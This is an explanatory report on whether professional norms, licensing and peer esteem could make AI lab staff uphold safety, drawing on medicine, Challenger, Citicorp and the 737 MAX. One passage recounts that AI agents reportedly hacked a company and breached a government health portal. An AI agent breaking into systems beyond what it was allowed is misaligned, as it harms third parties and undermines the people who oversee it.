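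INPO's inspection teams can include engineers from other companies because nuclear plants have few secrets from each other. An AI lab would be reluctant to let a competitor's researchers examine an unreleased model or sit in on a launch decision. Independent evaluators, like those Anthropic has let in, avoid this problem. But to reproduce INPO's ranking, the same people would have to inspect every lab by the same standards and present the results to all the chief executives together. They would also need an agreed definition of good practice. By the time INPO began, engineers had decades of experience with reactors, including the navy's, whereas people who test AI models still disagree about which results should stop a launch.

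The European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market could reinforce peer pressure among labs that sell in Europe, much as the NRC's power to close reactors does among nuclear plants. No federal agency in the United States has similar power to stop a lab from training a model. Insurers add little pressure either, because a lab doesn't need an insurer's approval to launch a model, whereas an American nuclear plant must carry insurance to keep its license.

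A group of labs could in theory expel a member for hiding test results. For the threat to work, the expelled lab would have to lose something it valued, such as access to shared information about attacks or the trust of large customers. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other, so an industry body might have to leave the penalties to a regulator or an independent certifier.

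Peer pressure could work without meeting all of these conditions. A private ranking would shame the leaders of low-ranked labs even if no regulator saw it, provided they trusted the inspectors and respected the peers who did see it. Getting labs to join may be the harder problem. INPO and Responsible Care each began after a disaster had frightened a whole industry, and even then only the nuclear companies agreed to let someone else grade them.

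## When doctors and engineers upheld safety against their employers or colleagues, and when they did not

Nuclear executives leave it to INPO's inspectors to judge one another's plants, but doctors and engineers are supposed to judge their colleagues and employers themselves. Their professional codes require them to put patients or the public ahead of loyalty to a colleague or an employer, and most of them learn this in training, years before they have to sacrifice anything for it. If professional identity can make people protect strangers even when it harms them to do so, the effect should be visible among doctors and engineers.

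### Reporting a dangerous doctor

Campbell, Regan and colleagues (2007), in *Professionalism in Medicine*, surveyed 1,662 American physicians and found that 96% thought physicians should report colleagues who are incompetent or impaired, for example by alcohol or illness. Of those who had known of such a colleague in the past three years, 45% admitted that they had at least once failed to report one (see the Commonwealth Fund's summary of the survey, *In the Literature*).

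In 2009 a team that included two of the same researchers asked a stricter question. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) found that 64% of 1,891 physicians "completely" agreed that physicians should report every case of an impaired or incompetent colleague. The 64% leaves out physicians who agreed only somewhat, so it doesn't show that support had collapsed since the first survey. About 17%, or 309 physicians, had direct knowledge of such a colleague in the previous three years, and 67% of these had reported the most recent one.

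The survey asked all 309 whether they had ever kept quiet for particular reasons, and they could choose more than one.

- 19% had thought that someone else was dealing with the problem.
- 15% had thought that nothing would happen.
- 12% had feared retribution.
- 10% had thought that it wasn't their responsibility.
- 9% had thought that the colleague would suffer too harsh a punishment.

American Medical News (2010) lists two more reasons at 8% each: not knowing how to report, and feeling that the same thing could easily happen to them.

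Fear ranks only third among the reasons. Two of the others reflect sympathy with the colleague, which is closer to loyalty. These figures may understate how much loyalty matters, because it is more comfortable to write "someone else was dealing with it" on a questionnaire than "he's my friend."

The most common reason for not reporting a colleague, the assumption that someone else will, is also the most worrying. Suppose three people know about a dangerous surgeon and each independently has a two-in-three chance of reporting him. The chance that nobody reports him is only 1 in 27. But if each assumes that one of the others will do it, their decisions aren't independent, and a surgeon everybody knows about may be no more likely to be reported than one whom a single colleague has noticed.

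About three quarters of physicians in hospitals and medical schools had reported their colleague, compared with 44% of those in practices of one or two doctors. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report a colleague, or may depend on other doctors for referrals. Among graduates of foreign medical schools, 45% had reported, compared with 73% of graduates of American ones, perhaps because the foreign graduates felt less secure. These comparisons rest on small numbers of doctors, and all the figures depend on doctors describing their own failures honestly and judging their colleagues correctly.

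Professional norms may still influence whether people report. *Measuring Professionalism in Medicine and Nursing* (2014), a survey of European hospital staff, found that professional attitudes predicted how inclined people were to report errors or poor performance, though being inclined to report is easier than reporting. Two thirds of the American physicians did report, a respectable share for such an unpleasant task, but many American states legally require it, so the reporting can't be credited to esteem alone.

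### Six years of warnings in Bristol

Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, reported the same problem for six years, whereas a survey treats reporting as a single decision.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in September 1988. He soon noticed that heart operations on children, performed by the surgeons James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, took longer than at a London hospital he knew. Their unit's report for 1989–90 gave a death rate of 37.5% for open-heart surgery on babies under one, against 18.8% for the United Kingdom. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* describes what he did in response.

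In 1989 Bolsin went to the professor of anesthesia, who told him to keep a record. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, who was about to become the hospital's chief executive, that the death rate was one of the highest in the country. Bolsin said Wisheart then called him in and rebuked him for going to outsiders. Wisheart denied that this meeting took place. In 1991 a senior colleague, who was also president of the national association of anesthetists, told Bolsin to "keep his head down." When Bolsin wrote in the minutes of a meeting that people had thought the death rate was "reaching crisis proportions," another anesthetist told him not to produce such minutes again.

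By the end of 1993 four professors at the university had seen Bolsin's figures or heard about them from him. Nobody told him he was wrong to collect them. They advised him to check the numbers and talk to the surgeons, and several shared his worry, but they themselves found it very hard to talk to the surgeons. In April 1994 a colleague arranged a dinner at a restaurant so that Bolsin and the professor of cardiac surgery could raise the matter with Wisheart. When the colleague asked whether there were any concerns, neither Bolsin nor the professor answered, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

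That July, Bolsin gave a government medical officer an envelope of data in a taxi, and the officer filed it without looking at it. In January 1995 nine doctors met to discuss whether Dhasmana should operate the next day on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. They agreed there was no clinical reason to cancel, though Bolsin dissented on other grounds. The hospital brought in outside experts only after Joshua had the operation and died. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* estimates that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit.

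#### Why it took so long

Wisheart's standing was a large part of the problem. He was one of the hospital's most senior surgeons and its medical director. Roylance, a longtime colleague, relied on him for advice and had him draft replies to complaints about the unit. The official procedure for concerns about a doctor, known as the "Three Wise Men," drew its members from three posts, and at one time Wisheart held two of them. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Learning from Bristol* accepts that Bolsin was in some awe of Wisheart and perhaps afraid of him. Even two professors of surgery made no progress. According to a colleague, Wisheart spoke to them "like a couple of schoolboys."

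Staff were loyal to their own professional group. Surgeons didn't like anesthetists telling them what to do, so a warning from Bolsin looked like an attack from another group. Colleagues who agreed with him about the deaths disapproved of how he had raised them, which gave them a respectable reason to keep their distance. The nurses had even less standing. Two of them felt they could make their views known only by refusing to assist at one type of operation.

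Prestige also worked against safety. The unit's doctors wanted Bristol to be at the leading edge, and in 1990 one of them hoped to be doing heart transplants within a year or two. Stopping the most difficult operations on babies would have meant giving up a national designation they were proud of. The panel called this "professional hubris."

But I would be wrong to explain everything by standing, and the Inquiry did not.

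Nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring results, and there were so few operations that the death rate varied widely from year to year. In 1990 it fell to 12.8%, better than the national figure, and in 1991 it was back up to 30%. Wisheart said his patients were sicker than average. Later analysis showed that this couldn't explain the gap, but an experienced surgeon could plausibly have believed it at the time. Bolsin also made mistakes. He misclassified four deaths, and he never took his data to Dhasmana, who was much more willing than Wisheart to admit his failings and had already stopped doing one operation on newborns because his results were poor.

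The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry concluded that Bolsin "persisted and he was right to do so." By then he had moved to Australia. His campaign had led to a hearing before the General Medical Council, The Independent noted, and in 1998 the council struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register. In 2013 the Royal College of Anaesthetists gave Bolsin a medal. Bolsin did gain esteem, but from the wider profession and years too late to help him in Bristol.

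### The night before the Challenger launch

Bolsin's colleagues mostly avoided the argument, but the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger argued their case in full, for more than two hours, with people who could have stopped the launch.

The company Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the rockets' sections. On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The seals had never flown colder than 53°F, and on that flight soot had got past some of them. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joints too slowly.

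The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from most of the people involved. On a conference call the evening before the launch, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Another Marshall manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

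In Utah two engineers, Arnie Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, kept arguing. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. In his account, published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls "cold stares," and a senior vice president, Jerry Mason, asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

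#### Changing hats

Mason's remark is famous because it seems to show Lund dropping his professional identity on request. Lund had opposed the launch as an engineer, but he approved it as a manager based on the same data.

Lund explained it differently. Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that the rocket was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and they couldn't. Boisjoly remembered the same reversal. When NASA asked for figures showing how much worse the seals would perform in the cold, he said he had none. Engineers are respected partly for being honest about the limits of their evidence, but that honesty counted against Boisjoly once he had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

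Professional norms also help explain the silence at the end of the call. Boisjoly believed managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He told the Commission that he'd had his say and saw no point in doing more. But the managers above Hardy and Mulloy never learned how strongly the engineers objected. Later that night Mulloy phoned the shuttle program's manager about the weather where ships would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals.

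It is unclear how much Hardy's disapproval changed anyone's mind. Lund said it made him wonder what he had missed, while Mason said it made little difference to him. The Commission thought Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer," a commercial motive rather than a desire for esteem.

Boisjoly testified about the meeting, and many of his coworkers and neighbors then shunned him. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award in 1988. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had also argued against the launch and testified. After members of Congress intervened, the company reversed the demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

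### Had the danger become normal?

According to the Rogers Commission, managers knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to pass on the warnings. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the same records and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

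Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The mistake had built up over several years. The design was based on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the seals. When engineers first found damage, they studied it, decided the safety margin was large enough and approved the next flight. Because that flight landed safely, they came to expect the damage. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the level they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the **normalization of deviance**.

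Some of the testimony fits her account well. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launches for six flights in a row. Boisjoly himself had a technical argument for continuing to fly in ordinary weather, and he used a chart of it on the night of the call. The engineers and managers had agreed for years that some damage was tolerable, but they disagreed about whether cold made it intolerable. The engineers based their case largely on one flight.

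Of the two explanations, Vaughan's is the more troubling for using esteem to promote safety. If managers had knowingly broken a standard, more fear of disgrace might have stopped them. But people feel no shame about conduct that everyone they respect considers normal. In Brennan and Pettit's terms, the average standard of conduct had shifted for the whole group, including the people who set it.

Her account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the half hour in Utah. Lund and Boisjoly both thought the burden of proof had shifted in an unusual way that night, and a group that saw nothing abnormal would hardly have needed to ask a vice president to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Both explanations can be partly true. Years of accepted damage made the engineers' warning look weak, and an important customer's displeasure gave managers a reason to treat it as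 weak.

### An engineer who reported himself

In 1978 William LeMessurier had to decide whether to disclose a danger, and he had no boss to overrule him. His firm had done the structural engineering for Citicorp Center, a new 59-story tower in Manhattan that stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. A student's question led him to recheck how diagonal winds would affect the frame. He had also learned that the contractor had bolted joints that LeMessurier expected to be welded. He calculated that a storm of the kind that hits New York about once every 16 years would be strong enough to bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that steadied it.

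Joe Morgenstern told the story in the New Yorker article *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (1995). LeMessurier thought about keeping quiet and about suicide before he told the architect's lawyers, his insurers and the bank. Welders worked at night for weeks to strengthen the joints. He had expected the disclosure to ruin him, but his insurers paid $2 million toward the repairs and people in his profession came to admire him. He is a rare example of someone who got credit for fixing a problem before it caused harm, although the public did not hear of it for 17 years.

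That delay is the main criticism of him. Eugene Kremer, a professor of architecture, argued in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* (2002) that the people in and around the tower had a right to know about the danger. Public statements at the time made the work sound routine, and a newspaper strike kept reporters from asking many questions. Other engineers also lost the chance to learn from the mistake. LeMessurier had been honest with the few people who could fix the building, but he had helped to mislead the much larger number it might have fallen on. Secrecy may, however, have made it easier for him and the bank to act quickly.

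In 2019 Sejun Park and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology analyzed a building of this shape with modern methods. Their results suggest that diagonal winds were less of a threat than LeMessurier had calculated. He still deserves credit for acting on the best estimate he had. But most of what we know about his motives comes from LeMessurier himself, who had been telling the story in lectures before Morgenstern heard of it.

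### Boeing engineers who worked for the regulator

Giving engineers official authority can strengthen their position. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees check much of the company's design work on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported directly to it. Since 2009, Boeing has chosen them, and they have reported to Boeing managers.

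This arrangement was in place while Boeing developed the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US House Transportation Committee published its investigation in September 2020.

Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to fly the new plane without training their pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training was required. An engineer who drew attention to MCAS therefore put a selling point at risk.

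Some Boeing employees did notice problems with MCAS. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the failure of a single sensor could set off the software. It could, and the plane went into service with that flaw. In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Engineers with delegated authority from the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

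The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding engineers who had been delegated to represent the regulator, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures don't show how many gave in to pressure.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the planes, had no delegated authority, but in June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 program to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Pierson, a former naval officer, testified that he said the military would stop for less, and that the program's head replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Production continued, and Pierson retired that summer. His case shows how little a warning could achieve, but it doesn't show that he foresaw the accidents, because investigators didn't trace either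 crash to the factory.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 to forbid companies from interfering with delegated engineers. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported in 2024 that the company had reorganized and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but could still retaliate against these engineers, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

### Who could see, who decided and who could stop the work

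| Case | Who could see the problem | Whose opinion counted most | The objector's protection or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Anesthetists, nurses and some surgeons, but not parents | Wisheart's | Little protection, and no power to stop operations |
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers and several managers, but not NASA's top officials | Thiokol's managers and their customer | A full hearing, but no veto |
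| Citicorp | LeMessurier and a few others | LeMessurier's, and then the bank's | He ran his own firm and had insurance |
| 737 MAX | Some Boeing engineers and pilots, while the FAA saw only part of it | Program managers' | Authority from the FAA, but pay from Boeing |

In all four cases, somebody with the right expertise saw a warning sign in time. Visibility to colleagues, which is essential according to the theory of esteem, was not enough. At Bristol it may have encouraged people to wait, because so many of them knew.

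In the three cases where objections failed, the objectors had to persuade someone who cared more about what someone else thought or wanted. Roylance trusted Wisheart, Lund was answering to NASA, and Boeing's managers had airlines to satisfy. Colleagues' respect for Bolsin or Boisjoly did not help much unless the person making the decision shared it. LeMessurier could act on his conscience because the decision to speak was his, and the people he told had strong reasons of their own to keep the tower standing.

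Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by firmly opposing it, since Hardy had said that he wouldn't overrule a contractor who advised against it. But that decision belonged to the company's managers, not the engineers who understood the seals. At an AI lab, it would similarly matter whether a release could be blocked by the people who had run the tests or by an executive who also had to answer for revenue. AI developers would have less to support them in refusing an order than most of the people in these cases, because they have no professional license that they could lose by following it.

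These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often professionals speak up or how often it works. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, managers listen to 90 of the objections, and one of the other ten launches ends in disaster. The public will hear only about the ignored objection that came before the disaster. Needless objections are also forgotten, along with the delays they caused. The physician surveys, by contrast, started from random samples. In the later one, doctors who had reported their most recent dangerous colleague outnumbered those who had kept quiet by two to one.

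## Whether AI development has what makes a profession's norms bind

An American doctor who thinks a colleague is dangerous can complain to a state board that has the power to take away the colleague's license. A researcher at a frontier lab can complain to a manager or a journalist, but neither can stop the colleague from doing the same work at another lab. Doctors' norms have at least six supports:

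- *A duty to someone outside the firm.* A doctor who refuses an order can say that she owes it to her patient.
- *Common training.* Students learn what counts as bad work before they have an employer to please.
- *A code* that is specific enough for colleagues to agree when someone has broken it.
- *Licensing*, which keeps people who haven't accepted the code out of the work.
- *Discipline by peers* who understand the work.
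- *The power to expel*, so that an offender can lose a livelihood as well as colleagues' respect.

Members learn from the first three what to admire and what to despise. The others reinforce those judgments with formal incentives, so good conduct in a licensed profession is never evidence that esteem alone works.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that such principles work in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Some of these gaps have since narrowed.

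**A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, but an AI developer, its customers and the people affected may all want different things. The duty to humanity that many lab staff would say they have is much vaguer than a doctor's duty to a patient, and people on both sides of a launch decision can appeal to it.

**A professional history.** Medicine rewrote its standards after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI had no such turning point in 2019, but it may have had one in 2026. *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face and reportedly breached an Australian government health portal. Company leaders responded by signing a self-policing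 agreement with the White House, but developers have not yet produced a professional code of their own.

**Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, guidelines and precedents that help doctors apply "do no harm" to a particular patient. This gap between medicine and AI development has probably narrowed the most. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) cites red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as a method that AI developers had already borrowed from cybersecurity. But labs still haven't agreed on which test results should stop a launch.

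**Accountability.** Computing's two largest professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel a member, but that person can keep working as before. Europe's new penalties for unsafe models apply to companies, not individual engineers.

Mittelstadt also cites a review of many studies, which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behavior. Codes helped only where organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

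### Showing developers a code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested one of these codes on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and said what they would do in 11 situations. In one, they could copy code to a personal drive to finish it at home, or stay late at the office. Each question offered two actions and an "unsure" option.

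About half the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any question, among either students or professionals.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it seems. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 30 percentage points or so on any one question, by a rough calculation. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general appeal to ethics. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and no colleague could see their answers. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when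 they had a code.

One question, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, asked whether participants would write software that could cheat a test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students and 42 of the 105 professionals had agreed. Only one of the professionals mentioned the scandal. Students who follow the news may just be more careful. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's point about history, since remembering the scandal seems to have been more useful than having a list of principles.

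### Who can afford to refuse?

A developer may know the right thing to do and still be afraid to do it. In *The social dilemma in AI development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) imagine a team that finds its hiring tool discriminates against minorities. A fairer tool would perform worse, and if the developers object, management can threaten to replace them. Developers had often described such situations to the researchers at conferences.

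Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that society would be best off if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals refrain because it would harm their own interests too much. Tech Monitor reports that in a survey by BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, 13% of respondents said their organizations had threatened them with discipline or dismissal if they reported ethical concerns about AI. The respondents were IT staff in general, whereas senior lab researchers are harder to replace.

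Strümke and colleagues propose a mandatory license for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. A developer could then refuse an unethical task because any replacement would be bound by the same code and could also lose their license. If no company could find people willing to do the work, careful companies would also stop losing business to careless ones. Strümke and colleagues therefore think it is better to start with developers than with companies.

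### Licenses and malpractice

In the most detailed plan, Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes a federal board that would license anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would need approved training, including courses in safety and ethics, and would have to follow detailed technical standards. A tribunal could fine them, suspend them or revoke their licenses.

People harmed by a product could also sue its engineers for malpractice. A jury in an ordinary negligence case can decide that a whole industry has been careless, but in a malpractice case the court asks other experts whether the defendant did what competent members of the profession customarily do. That standard would protect engineers who follow good practice and give them a reason to refuse orders that conflict with it. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating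 them negligently. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance, so they too would have a reason not to give such orders.

Sharma also wants one person to answer for each product. In 1981 walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The lead engineer argued that someone else was responsible for the faulty part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer who approves a design with their seal is responsible for all of it. A similar rule at a lab would address the most common excuse in the survey of physicians, that someone else was handling the problem.

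But if one licensed engineer can approve a launch, the lab only has to find one who is willing. Suppose it has 50 licensed engineers and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one will sign is still about 92%. If the launch needed ten of them, the lab would almost certainly not find enough. A license therefore protects better against work that takes a whole team than against an approval that one person can give.

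Another weakness of the malpractice standard is that it defers to custom. If every lab launches models with unexplained test results, doing so is not malpractice. The slow acceptance of danger that Vaughan described at NASA would then be a legal defense. Sharma counts the standard's tolerance of minority opinions as an advantage because it leaves room for experiment, but an executive who wants to launch can usually find a respectable expert who agrees. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) would favor strict liability for now, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts would turn to the malpractice standard later, for questions on which experts can't agree.

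### Where licensing could fail

Sharma would let the board decide whether the term "AI engineer" covers people who compile training data or test models. She would also exempt research labs, because researchers aren't building systems for the public. This exemption could leave a serious gap at frontier labs, since an agent can break into another company's computers before its model is released. A license for engineers also wouldn't bind an executive who overrules them. Futurescot reports that BCS wants chief executives and directors to share the responsibility, which is close to Frank and Pettit's idea of turning executives into professionals.

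Existing companies might also take control of the profession. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology firms could "support" the organizations that write the codes, and so shape what the codes require. In medicine, as Sharma acknowledges, doctors have used their control of licensing boards to keep competitors out, while the boards often lack the staff to discipline bad doctors. She suggests giving half the board seats to people who don't practice the profession and letting another agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforce the standards. That may be harder in AI than in medicine, because few people outside the labs have worked on the most advanced models.

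Licenses are national, but labs hire worldwide and their models can reach users anywhere. Sharma told Gosier that American labs wouldn't slow down unless rival countries agreed to as well, since Chinese developers were producing comparably powerful models. A country could still require a licensed engineer to approve any model sold there, which would cover foreign labs unless they were willing to give up its customers.

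The technology may also change faster than a profession can write rules for it. Sharma's example of a good standard is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years, whereas OpenAI launched three models in September 2026 alone. She replies that engineers can update a code faster than legislators can update a law, and that professions usually start with crude rules against the worst conduct. Her reply seems right for a rule such as "never hide a test result from the people approving the launch," which would survive any change in the technology, but it is less convincing for rules about which tests to run.

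### When a safety norm looks like a cartel

Professional norms apply across companies, so people who work for competitors have to agree on them. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O’Keefe, 2021) reviews how American courts have applied these rules to professions.

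| Case | What the professionals had agreed | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldfarb* (1975) | Minimum fees for lawyers | Illegal, though a footnote said that a profession's public service might sometimes justify different treatment |
| *Professional Engineers* (1978) | No competitive bidding, because low bids might lead to unsafe work | Illegal, and a danger to public safety was no defense |
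| *Wilk* (1983) | No professional dealings with chiropractors, whom the doctors considered unscientific | The rule of reason applied |
| *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) | No X-rays for insurers who wanted to check whether treatment was necessary | Illegal, despite the claim that the rule protected patients |
| *California Dental* (1999) | Limits on advertising low prices | The rule of reason applied, because patients find dental services hard to judge |

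O'Keefe concludes that a rule could get this more lenient review if a professional body issues it, it doesn't directly limit prices or output, and it corrects a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge quality. A code that forbids engineers from building unsafe AI might qualify. The body that issued it could still lose in court, as the American Medical Association eventually did in the chiropractors' case.

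Under antitrust law, only benefits to customers count in an agreement's favor. Protecting strangers from a catastrophe does not help justify an agreement, although that is the main reason many people want one. Some norms are therefore much safer to adopt than others. Engineering societies already have rules about individual honesty. In 2015 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers decided that an engineer could not write software that understated a power plant's pollution. Apart from the 1978 case, O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to an engineering code. An agreement not to train a more powerful model for six months is much riskier, because it looks like a limit on output.

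A lawsuit filed in September 2026 may make lab staff more cautious about declaring shared norms in public, even if it fails. Four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, after the companies' leaders publicly backed a proposal by Dario Amodei. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But they cite a July statement by lab employees as an early sign of coordination. Just Security reports that company lawyers are already wary of letting researchers work on security with their counterparts elsewhere.

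AI companies have asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," meaning that it would protect the companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In July, a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a narrower bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which deals with how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models.

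### Oaths and registers so far

The steps toward a profession in 2025 and 2026 have been small, and none of them can stop anyone from working at a lab. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for training and deploying its models (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*). But staff can't easily use that code against the employer that wrote it.

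BCS has gone further, publishing a report in June 2025 that called for AI professionals to register with a professional body (Engineering Council, *Engage newsletter*, 2026). It has also promised to strip chartered status, its mark of professional standing, from any member who broke its code in the Post Office scandal (Turner, in *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be ‘Struck Off’ Like Doctors?*). In that scandal, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of British branch managers. Losing chartered status would be embarrassing, but the person could still work in computing.

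A group of theologians and other scholars met at Oxford University in September 2025 to draft an oath for people who work in AI. Drake (2026), in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*, says that people in the industry had come to them for ethical guidance. The group has started with an open letter, which listed 97 confirmed signatories on its web page (OCTAI, *Oxford Open Letter on AI*). It plans to form a fellowship of people who take the oath, mainly for those who don't run companies but still face moral choices in their daily work. The fellowship could give a junior researcher an audience outside her employer, but only if enough people whose respect she wants join.

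## What AI lab staff say they admire and fear

Surveys rarely single out lab staff, though asking them directly would be the obvious way to learn whose respect they want. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers in general whether AI could have experiences, suggests that future surveys focus on the people building frontier systems. For now, the most detailed account of what those people believe comes from a journalist who talked to them privately.

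### Why they keep building

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, had a series of hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and others strangers. In June 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that almost all of the researchers had no idea what to tell an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future, because they expected so many jobs to disappear. She added that it isn't unusual for lab researchers to think there's something like a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody.

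She asked them why they were building it anyway, and their answers were mostly of these kinds:

- *Hope.* Probably the most common answer was that AI could cure diseases and make goods cheap for everyone, which made the risk worth taking.
- *Inevitability.* If one lab left the race the others would carry on, so a careful person could do more good by staying.
- *A stake.* Some wanted equity in a lab, because they feared that people without it would have no economic power once AI did most of the work.

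None of these answers is about being admired, but few people would tell a journalist that they work for admiration. In *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a 2025 essay on her site jasmi.news, Sun describes a young man at a book club who confessed that his OpenAI bonus would be only an extra $300,000, and who was ashamed that he had missed the $1 million tier. Sun argues that once everyone can meet their basic needs, money becomes a competition for status. For someone like him, a bonus is both a formal incentive and a mark of esteem, and it would be hard to say which he was working for.

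Sun doesn't say how many researchers she interviewed, and nobody can check what they told her. Her account is best read as a well-placed observer's description of the opinions in circulation, with little indication of how common each one is.

### "Doomer" as an insult

In Silicon Valley, a "doomer" expects AI to end in disaster and a "decel" wants to slow it down. In a playful essay on the slang of 2025, Sun writes that being either is "the lowest-status thing a person can be." Sun's explanation is that the area's rival factions all believe in technology, markets and brilliant individuals, while doomers and decels doubt all three.

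She was more careful in the interview. She said that mostly investors and startup founders use the insult, and that the claim is "less true at the AI labs," where many people are doomers themselves. So her essay isn't evidence that worried researchers are outcasts at work.

Sun thinks the label mostly affects people who are young and still choosing a career. Talent is scarce, and if caution looks timid, fewer young people will choose safety over capabilities work. She also describes a fashion for "vice signaling," in which startups such as Cluely, which used the slogan "Cheat on everything," boast about being transgressive.

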